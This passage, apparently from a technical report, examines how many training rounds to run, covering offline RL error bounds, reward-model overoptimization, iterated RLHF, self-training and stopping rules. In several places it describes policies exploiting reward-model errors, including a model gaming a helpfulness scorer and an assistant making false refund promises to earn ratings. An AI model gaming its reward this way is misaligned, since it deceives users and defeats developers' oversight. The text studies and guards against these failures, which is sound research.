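The benchmark comparison mentioned earlier had three versions. One-step training ran a single round, and multi-step training ran five rounds with the same total number of gradient steps on the policy. Iterative training alternated small updates to the policy and the critic. All three used anchored updates, which penalized KL divergence from the imitated demonstrator. For each version, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, chose the best by running the policies in the simulator, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

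| Robot and data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
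| Walker, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

With medium data, one round scored clearly higher than several on all three robots. The anchor did not make the later rounds harmless, because each new evaluation could introduce new errors. With random data, several rounds scored higher than one on two of the three robots, though every score was low. One-step training was also less sensitive to the penalty strength, which matters to a developer who can't test six versions of an assistant on real customers.

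In another experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium data for the half-cheetah. One round overtook iterative training with a surprisingly small share of medium data. They expect more rounds to help when the dataset is large and the demonstrator has tried many different actions in many different situations, but they could not give a precise rule. Choi, Cho and Hong's results with chains of small steps show that step size also matters.

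### How much damage errors can do

A classical result bounds how much a single greedy round can lower the policy's value. If the critic's estimate of the current policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every situation before every greedy round, each round can lower the value by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. These losses can add up, so ten rounds could lower the value by up to $1{,}980\varepsilon$.

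If the rounds continue indefinitely, the eventual gap to the optimum satisfies

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\; \max_s \big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $19{,}800\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the critic is accurate to within about 0.005 everywhere.

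*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) describes an example that reaches this bound, so no general proof can improve on it. An agent in a long corridor can step towards position 1 without penalty, or stay where it is and incur a penalty, which is larger further out. The best policy always steps towards position 1. The rounds start from this policy, and in each one the critic makes errors of size $\varepsilon$ at only two neighbouring positions. If ties go the wrong way, the first round produces a policy that stays at position 2 forever, for a loss of $198\varepsilon$. The second round corrects this mistake but makes the agent stay at position 3, for a loss of $394\varepsilon$. The loss is about $1{,}893\varepsilon$ after ten rounds and about $12{,}553\varepsilon$ after a hundred.

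This is a worst case, and Bertsekas (2010) notes in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* that the long-run bound is usually pessimistic in practice. However, the bound assumes that the critic is equally accurate in every round, but with fixed records, distribution shift tends to make $\varepsilon$ larger in later rounds.

### Policies that never settle

Bertsekas shows that if the rounds eventually stop changing the policy, the long-run gap is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times smaller when $\gamma$ is 0.99. But when the rounds are approximate, the policy may never stop changing. If the same policy always leads to the same estimates, and those estimates to the same next policy, a procedure with finitely many policies must eventually either stay at one policy or cycle through several.

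Bertsekas gives an example with two situations, A and B. The agent always returns to A from B. At A, it can leave for B and earn nothing, or try to stay and earn an average reward of 1. The critic is too simple to represent the true values because it always gives B twice the value of A.

Suppose an attempt to stay succeeds 90% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the current policy always leaves, it earns nothing, and the critic correctly values both situations at 0. Trying to stay then looks better, so the next greedy round switches to it. The new policy's true value from A is about 91, but the standard fitting method estimates 8.8 for A and 17.7 for B. Leaving for B now looks better, so the following round switches back.

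A developer who starts from the resulting policy would get the best policy after one, three or five rounds, and a worthless one after two, four or six. Fresh data would not help, because the problem is the form of the critic.

Tetris may be a larger example. Programs that ran approximate policy iteration with a standard set of 22 features of the board averaged a few thousand points. Policies found by a random search over weights for the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. The features therefore allow a much better policy, and Bertsekas argues that cycling among poor policies probably kept the rounds from reaching it.

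Greedy rounds are prone to this because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch an action's probability from 0 to 1. Metelli and colleagues describe soft rounds as a remedy. If the new policy visits much the same situations as the old one, the old action values remain a good guide to the new policy's performance. Scherrer and Lesner instead propose rotating through the policies from many recent rounds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this brings the long-run guarantee close to $198\varepsilon$ without requiring the policies to settle.

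### One round as a form of caution

A developer can also run many rounds with *critic regularization*, which makes the critic more cautious by lowering the scores of actions that the new policy takes more often than the demonstrator did. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proves that, at one particular regularization strength, this method gives the same policy as a single round.

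Write $\beta$ for the demonstrator's policy. When the strength of the regularization is 1, the critic's scores for any new policy $\pi$ converge to

$$Q^\beta(s,a)\,\frac{\beta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The critic values a situation by averaging these scores, weighted by the probabilities in $\pi$. The two appearances of $\pi$ cancel, which leaves the value under the demonstrator. However many rounds the developer runs, the critic rates each action as if the demonstrator will take every action after it, just as in a first round.

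In this method, the policy maximizes the average logarithm of its scores. This is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of $Q^\beta$ minus the KL divergence from the demonstrator, which is a single anchored round. The resulting policy is proportional to $\beta(a|s)\,Q^\beta(s,a)$. In the missing-parcel example, the clerk's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 57%, 40% and 4%.

The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, positive rewards, exact estimates and a particular way of training the critic. In small grid problems that met these conditions, the two methods' action probabilities matched almost perfectly. Practical methods match less closely. On most of 100 random grids, a widely used form of critic regularization chose the same actions as one-step training much more often than chance. On one grid examined more closely, the match was best at a moderate strength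 of regularization.

So a cap of one round applies a definite amount of caution about actions that the records don't cover. Caution can also reduce performance. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grids, both methods steered the agent away from the reward in several squares, because they valued each move as if a random demonstrator would make all the later moves.

### Pushing a reward model too far

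If each reply from a language model counts as one decision, overestimates have no later decisions to spread through. But selection can still favour replies that the reward model scores too highly. As the policy changes, its replies may also become less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate every reply would have cost too much, so the researchers used scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, then optimized policies against the proxies.

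They used two methods. One was best-of-$n$ selection. The other was PPO, a reinforcement learning method that takes many small steps and limits each step's movement from a recent policy. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

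Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two curves, and $\beta$ no longer stands for a policy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

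Running $k$ rounds of best-of-two selection against a fixed scorer is equivalent to keeping the best of $2^k$ drafts, so we can express the best-of-$n$ curve in terms of rounds. The next table shows the true score for invented values, with $\alpha = 1$ and two values of $\beta$.

| Rounds of best-of-two | Weaker reward model ($\beta = 0.4$) | Stronger reward model ($\beta = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
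| 2 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| 14 | −0.53 | 1.21 |

A cap of ten rounds is ideal for the stronger reward model, but with the weaker one it loses nearly all the gain. The two look much alike after one round. The peak can be even more sensitive in reinforcement learning, where lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 with $\alpha$ at 1 moves it from 7.4 nats to 20.

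Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. In reinforcement learning they could treat $\alpha$ as constant, so a larger reward model moved the peak further out and made it higher. More data also gave better gold scores and less over-optimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

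Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell. The optimization method had a large effect, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect on the scores. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

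One question in their data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus scored a strange answer higher than the correct one, which shows that it too is only a proxy for what people want.

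### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well with GPT-4's judgements as the true objective, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats over-optimization as an important practical problem.

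*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined training that encourages varied replies instead of penalizing distance from the original model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized even when the researchers limited each update extremely tightly. Each limit was measured from the latest version of the model, so tiny updates could still add up. Models of other sizes reached similar KL divergences without immediate collapse, so a budget that works for one model may fail for another.

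The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues had no simple law for how the best distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are normally distributed. After $M$ comparisons, with a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

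$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies and provide no information about the rest. Even with perfect information about those replies, the expected value of the best one grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$ if values are normally distributed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, a larger budget lets the policy change more but adds no information about which changes would improve it.

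The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to the budget, about as much as each later round of best-of-two selection uses. In this model, one more useful round takes at least twice as much data. The selection procedure that Aouad and colleagues use to prove the law is achievable needs about four times as much.

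They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. The experiments therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact formula. They do not show whether the law holds for human preferences.

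### What a cap of one can fix

With a cap of one round, the assistant in the voucher example never reaches the point where two lucky ratings change how it handles every complaint. But the cap doesn't limit how strong the selection is within that round. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ experiments selected from as many as 60,000 replies in a single round. When each reply is a separate decision, one round can therefore go well past the peak.

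The case for stopping after one round also weakens as the data improve. With complete and accurate records of how customers respond, the critic would make no estimation errors, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues' reasons for stopping would no longer apply. More rounds would then reliably produce more stars, including those customers give for false refunds. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their experiments, where they measure the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

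## More rounds when the critic is retrained or is the model itself

When the critic never changes, later rounds can build on its mistakes. If developers collect new data between rounds and retrain the critic, an extra round may instead undo earlier damage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of commercial language models normally keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

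The voucher example shows how the repair works. Two lucky ratings made the critic value a voucher at 4 when it was worth 0, and after two rounds the assistant was sending every customer a voucher. Suppose instead that the shop collects ratings on 20,000 new complaints after each round and adds them to its records. The ratings collected after the first round don't help, because the assistant settles every complaint immediately and nobody receives a voucher. In the second round the assistant again switches to sending everyone a voucher, but this produces 20,000 ratings of vouchers, which average 0. The critic's estimate falls from 4 to 0.0004, and in the third round the assistant goes back to settling every complaint immediately.

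A cap of two rounds would have left the shop with the worst policy in the series. But the new data corrected the mistake only after the assistant had made it with 20,000 customers, which would be too late if the mistake were one the shop couldn't survive.

### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge, and its scores served as the true objective. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model already trained on example answers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some experiments.

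In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, repeating nearly every version with eight random seeds. They also compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

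| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's data, all rounds' data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all the models so far, or a single model made by averaging their parameters |
| Starting policy | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

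Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round under every combination of choices. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at those distances with every way of combining the data, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. The proxy's scores also matched the judge's more closely with each round. Most methods gained little after the third round.

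Using all the preference data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Combining the small reward models did only about as well as using the latest one alone. With the larger reward models, taking the average or lowest score did almost as well as pooling all the data.

Whether a run could recover from early over-optimization depended on the policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the earlier training, which had left the policy's answers too similar for further rounds to improve them. Blending policies gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still could not recover.

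An extra round can therefore repair the critic without repairing the policy. Restarting the policy each round discards the damaged policy but keeps the better critic. After four rounds with restarts, the policy has had only 6,000 PPO steps, compared with 24,000 if each round continues from the last, and the earlier rounds affect it only through the reward model. With restarts, a cap on rounds therefore limits how often the critic improves, while the length of a single round limits how far the policy moves.

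Those single rounds were very long. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was 0.0001 points per nat, so moving 200 nats incurred a penalty of only 0.02 points. The best-of-N caps that were derived from a thousandfold limit on risk allowed about 5 nats. So even with restarts, these policies moved much further from the demonstrator than any useful limit would allow.

### When new data don't repair the critic

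An existing theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, further rounds eventually reach a stable reward model, meaning one that comes out unchanged after a developer optimizes a policy against it, collects new preferences and retrains. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that their procedure reaches a stable reward model.

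Retraining can even make the critic's errors worse. In iterative RLHF, the policy's answers become the next training data for the critic, which is a reward model. Each change to the policy therefore affects the future critic as well as the current score, but standard methods optimize only for the current score. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can create a loop in which the policy exploits an error in the critic and the resulting data reinforce that error.

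They demonstrated the problem in a simulation where each action was a list of ten numbers and the true score peaked at one particular list. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the best action, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model's errors. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true scores, and a larger one could help substantially. A model that is too small may be able to correct its scores for one kind of action only by making its scores for others less accurate. Training on recent samples alone can also erase what the model learned from earlier ones, which may partly explain why pooling all the data worked so well for Wolf and colleagues.

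Gauthier and colleagues propose lowering the scores of answers that the reward model seems to overrate, which they identify from how its scores change as it is retrained. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model as the simulated judge. Excluding ties, answers from the model trained with this correction beat those from standard training in 54.6% of comparisons, or 63.2% when the correction could use the judge's own preferences. These results suggest that the correction helps, but they don't show that standard training got worse over successive rounds.

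### Models that learn from their own solutions

Developers can also improve a model by training it on the best of its own work. The best-known methods are STaR and ReST-EM, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, describe and test. STaR works as follows:

1. Train a base model on a small set of worked solutions.
2. Have the trained model write one solution to each question in a larger set, where the developer has the final answers but no worked solutions.
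3. Keep the solutions whose final answers are correct.
4. Train the base model again, from the beginning, on the original worked solutions and the ones just kept.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

ReST-EM changes the second step. The model writes several solutions to each question (ten in these experiments), and the developer keeps all the correct ones. The critic in both methods is an answer key from outside the model, although people often call this kind of training self-improvement.

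With unlimited samples and perfect training, a round would have a simple effect. If the model answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p(q)$, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|q) = \begin{cases} \pi_t(a|q)/p(q) & \text{if the final answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, the round makes each correct solution five times as likely and removes the incorrect ones. A second round would change nothing, as with the shop's single replies.

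Real rounds use limited data, so later ones can still help. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, point out that a better model has more of its solutions accepted, which gives the next round more to train on. Let $x_t$ be the model's accuracy after $t$ rounds. Under their assumptions, and leaving out some small corrections, the guarantee has the form

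$$x_{t+1} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{A}{\sqrt{x_t}},$$

where $A$ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. Suppose $A$ is 0.3 and the model starts at 20%. Its guaranteed accuracy after each of the first five rounds is 33%, 48%, 57%, 60% and 61%, and it levels off at about 62%. With four times as many questions, it would level off at about 84%. A model that starts at 10% gets no such help, because the guarantee falls to 5% after one round. These figures are minimums, so a real model may keep improving after its guarantee has levelled off.

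Restarting from the base model in step 4 protects less than the restarts in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, because the latest model generates the new training solutions. Any of its bad habits that pass the filter can return through the data.

### From three rounds to five

Zhong and colleagues compared these methods with their own, HSIR, on three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The table gives the average accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

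| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

They then ran five rounds with the smallest model on the medical questions. STaR and ReST-EM both improved at first and then declined. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round.

The researchers suspect that the first two methods overfit to easy questions, which supply most of the correct solutions. Even the largest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the medical questions. HSIR rebalances the data by searching failed solutions for a point where the model had already reached the right answer. It cuts the solution there and prompts the model to answer immediately. It also discards repetitive solutions.

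For nearly 70% of the questions that a model had failed ten times, at least one failed solution could be rescued in this way. But each medical question has only four options, so a solution that goes through them one by one may reach the right one by luck.

Training a model on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning can do lasting damage. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters went through five rounds of training on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, with a different filter in each version. One version kept a random solution to each problem, another kept solutions that matched the answer key, and a third kept solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer. The strictest filter also used a program to check the arithmetic and intermediate values. In the first round,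 it rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct final answers. The table shows accuracy on test problems, which was 80.5% before training.

| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Answer key | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Most common answer | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Answer and working | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

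The best cap would have been one round without a filter and three with the answer key, while the strictest filter was still producing gains in the fifth. After one round, the three filtered versions were within a point of each other, so a developer could not have told at that point which would keep improving longest. Zhang tested only one small model, and the declines with the answer key and the most common answer were about a point. *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, a 2026 paper on computer code, supports the general finding. It changes only the filter and attributes the difference in gains to the filter's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

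Even under the strictest filter, a solution passed the arithmetic check automatically if the program found no arithmetic it could read. More rounds could in principle favour such solutions.

### When the model checks its own work

Some methods have the model judge its own solutions instead of using an answer key. This can work because models are often better at choosing a good solution from several than at writing one. Training on the chosen solutions narrows this gap, which leaves less to gain from further training.

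Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its own response a high probability. Let $U_s$ be the average uncertainty of single responses, and $U_v$ the average for responses that the model selects from several. The *solver–verifier gap* is $G = U_s - U_v$. In simplified notation, they assume that

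$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -b\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad a > b \ge 0.$$

Here $t$ counts rounds, $a$ and $b$ set how quickly writing and choosing improve, and $G_\infty$ is the gap that remains at the end. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially:

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-(a-b)t}.$$

The total fall in $U_s$ is $\frac{a}{a-b}(G_0 - G_\infty)$. If writing improves four times as fast as choosing, the model's writing improves by four thirds of the amount by which the gap closes. If each round halves the remaining gain, three rounds give 87.5% of the total gain and five give 97%.

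Over ten rounds of training, the equations explained more than 90% of the variation for a small model called Phi-4-mini. However, Sun and colleagues assumed the form of the equations instead of deriving it from how neural networks learn. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer, but in these experiments certainty and accuracy rose together. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on MATH, a set of maths problems, rose from 30.3% to 45.1%.

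*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also found diminishing gains in all four of its independent training runs. The share of easy problems the model could solve within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard problems, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains end because the model has reached its own limit or because its ability to check solutions has. They used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote solutions and then judged each one several times. The researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts agreed often enough, and trained it to prefer those it had judged correct. For comparison,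 they replaced its verdicts with the true answers in some rounds.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-checked round | 40.7% |
| Two self-checked rounds, best setting | 43.3% |
| Three self-checked rounds, best setting | 44.1% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| One self-checked round, then one with true answers | 53.2% |
| Two self-checked rounds, then one with true answers | 52.6% |

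Progress nearly stopped after the second self-checked round. Three of the four settings tried in the third round scored below the best two-round result, though most of these differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds. A single round with true answers then raised accuracy by about nine points, so the model could still learn, but its own verdicts had become too unreliable to improve it much further.

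The model's size also mattered. In three of the four settings, a model with 1 billion parameters became less accurate when it checked its own work, so even one round was too many. A model with 12 billion parameters did much better when it also criticized and revised its solutions, reaching 52.8% after one round, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with true answers.

Self-checked training mostly made the models more consistent. They solved more problems on the first attempt, but the share they could solve at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. Qi and colleagues conclude that this training mainly strengthens solutions a model could already find. The training is therefore less likely to produce entirely new behaviour, but it can still make a rare and harmful behaviour common if the model's own verdicts favour it.

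### Why a plateau is not a safety limit

Stopping when gains flatten after three rounds may be sensible for saving compute, but three is not a natural limit, because the plateau lasts only as long as the critic stays the same. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one way to end such a plateau. The researchers trained a critic to find flaws in plausible but wrong solutions, using correct solutions as a guide. They then trained the solver with this critic's feedback, and the solver improved beyond the level where the standard method had stalled.

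A better critic doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the models' chosen solutions with solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.5%, this raised the final accuracy of two small models by 1.2 and 3.4 points. On GSM8K, where the small models had already come within three points of DeepSeek-V3's 91.2%, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8. The outside solutions helped more where DeepSeek-V3 was further ahead of the small models. Adding them early, late or throughout made little difference.

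A policy can also keep changing while its score stays flat. Zhong and colleagues tested IRPO, which trains a model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones and re-centres the updates on the latest version of the model. They trained the largest Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and also tested it on the medical questions.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (used for training) | 91.4% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
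| Medical questions (not used for training) | 52.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% |

The second and third rounds barely improved the maths scores, which showed no sign that the model had lost 11 points on the medical questions. With HSIR's choice of training solutions, the same kind of re-centred training kept medical accuracy at about 53.5% through all three rounds. The loss therefore depended on both which solutions the model learned from and how many rounds it went through.

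## Rules for deciding when to stop

A developer who sets a cap has to predict before the first round how large the rounds will be and how far the critic can be trusted. For a cap based on the density ratio, the developer also has to know how often the clerk causes disasters. A stopping rule can respond to what happens during training, such as the late declines in accuracy in some of the self-training experiments, but every stopping rule depends on some information that the critic's scores don't contain.

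### Checking against a trusted score

The simplest rule is to score the assistant after each round on a measure not used in training, and stop when that score falls. The shop's owner could read a sample of replies and mark each one acceptable or not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements of this kind, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, reports that the model learned to exploit a reward model that scored helpfulness, and that its performance on complex reasoning got worse. A separate test is useful because the helpfulness score alone would not have revealed this decline.

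Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared stopping training at a fixed point with stopping based on a trusted score. They simulated a computing platform with 200 training jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the trusted score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others it kept rising. One rule stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of its planned length. Another stopped a job when its training loss levelled off. The paper's own rule, *EvalStop*, stopped a job after two consecutive falls in the trusted score and kept the best saved version.

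| Rule | Over-optimizing jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Two falls in the trusted score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The last column includes jobs that used other training methods, which the fixed rule did not affect. The rule stopped all the healthy RLHF jobs. A fixed stopping point also worked poorly for the over-optimizing jobs, because 65% came after the peak for some and before it for others.

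These results come entirely from artificial training curves, in which healthy runs always improved apart from noise. A real healthy run may level off instead. If the assistant's quality is constant and each score has independent random error, three scores in a row will be in falling order one time in six, and the chance of a false alarm over six evaluations is about half. When Zhang and colleagues made the scores much noisier, the share of stopped jobs that were really over-optimizing fell to 81%, and the rule missed 30% of the jobs it should have stopped.

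More judgements reduce the noise, but they take time. Suppose the share of acceptable replies falls from 90% to 88%. The owner would have to read about 2,000 replies after each round for this drop to be twice its standard error. A sample of that size would still almost certainly miss a disastrous reply that occurs once in a million.

A trusted score also can't show a peak until training has passed it. Checking more often shortens the delay. In the simulation, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. Going back to the best saved version fixes the assistant, but it doesn't undo the bad replies customers have already received.

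### Stopping at a fixed distance

A developer can also stop when the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence from the clerk. Nobody has to judge the replies, because the developer can calculate the divergence from the probabilities that the two policies assign to them. This rule also allows more rounds when the step size is smaller. In the earlier example, where the critic scored a false refund promise one point above an honest answer, a limit of 2 nats would allow four rounds with a step size of 1, or 49 rounds with a step size of 0.1. After 49 rounds, however, the assistant would make the false promise 58% of the time.

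The right cap on rounds depends on the critic. The best number of rounds also differed between the two invented reward models used earlier to illustrate over-optimization. The true score peaks at 6.25 nats with the stronger model and at about 1.6 nats with the weaker one.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared a KL penalty with early stopping guided by a detector of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 and had GPT-4 compare the answers. Early stopping gave better results than the penalty, which had restricted the policy too much. This favours checking the policy's behaviour over limiting how far it moves from its starting point, provided that the detector can recognize the hacking.

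### Comparing the gain with the movement

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. In each round, the developer divides the gain in proxy reward by the amount the assistant's behaviour changes, and stops when this ratio falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the proxy could differ from the true objective.

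The rule describes a policy by its occupancy measure, here a list of how often the policy is expected to take each action in each situation, with later times discounted. The reward is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the policy's expected total reward.

Both lists are therefore arrows in the same space, with one dimension per entry. But changing a policy can't move its arrow in every direction. For example, if every correspondence starts with the same message, a bonus for that message raises every policy's total equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts of the reward by projecting it onto the directions in which policies can differ.

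Write $\mu_i$ for the occupancy measure of policy $\pi_i$, $J(\pi_i)$ for its expected total proxy reward, and $M\hat R$ for the projected proxy reward. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the projected proxy reward and the projected true reward. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin\theta \;\lVert M\hat R \rVert.$$

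The double bars mean length. The left-hand side is the slope of the next round, which is the proxy gain per unit of behavioural change. The length of $M\hat R$ is the steepest slope possible, which a round achieves only if it moves exactly in the proxy's direction. The developer computes $\pi_{i+1}$ to run the test, but keeps $\pi_i$ if the round fails the test.

Compass directions help explain why the sine appears. Suppose the proxy points due north and the true objective points somewhere within $\theta = 30°$ of north. Someone who walks 53° east of north is at most 83° away from the true direction, so they are still making at least a little progress. Someone who walks 73° east of north could be 103° away and moving backward. A walk is certain to do no harm only if its angle from north plus $\theta$ is at most 90°. The slope divided by the length of $M\hat R$ is the cosine of the walk's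 angle from north, and that cosine is at least $\sin\theta$ exactly when this condition holds.

Suppose the projected proxy and true rewards both have length 1, and three rounds have slopes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The last two columns show the lowest possible true gain per unit of behavioural change.

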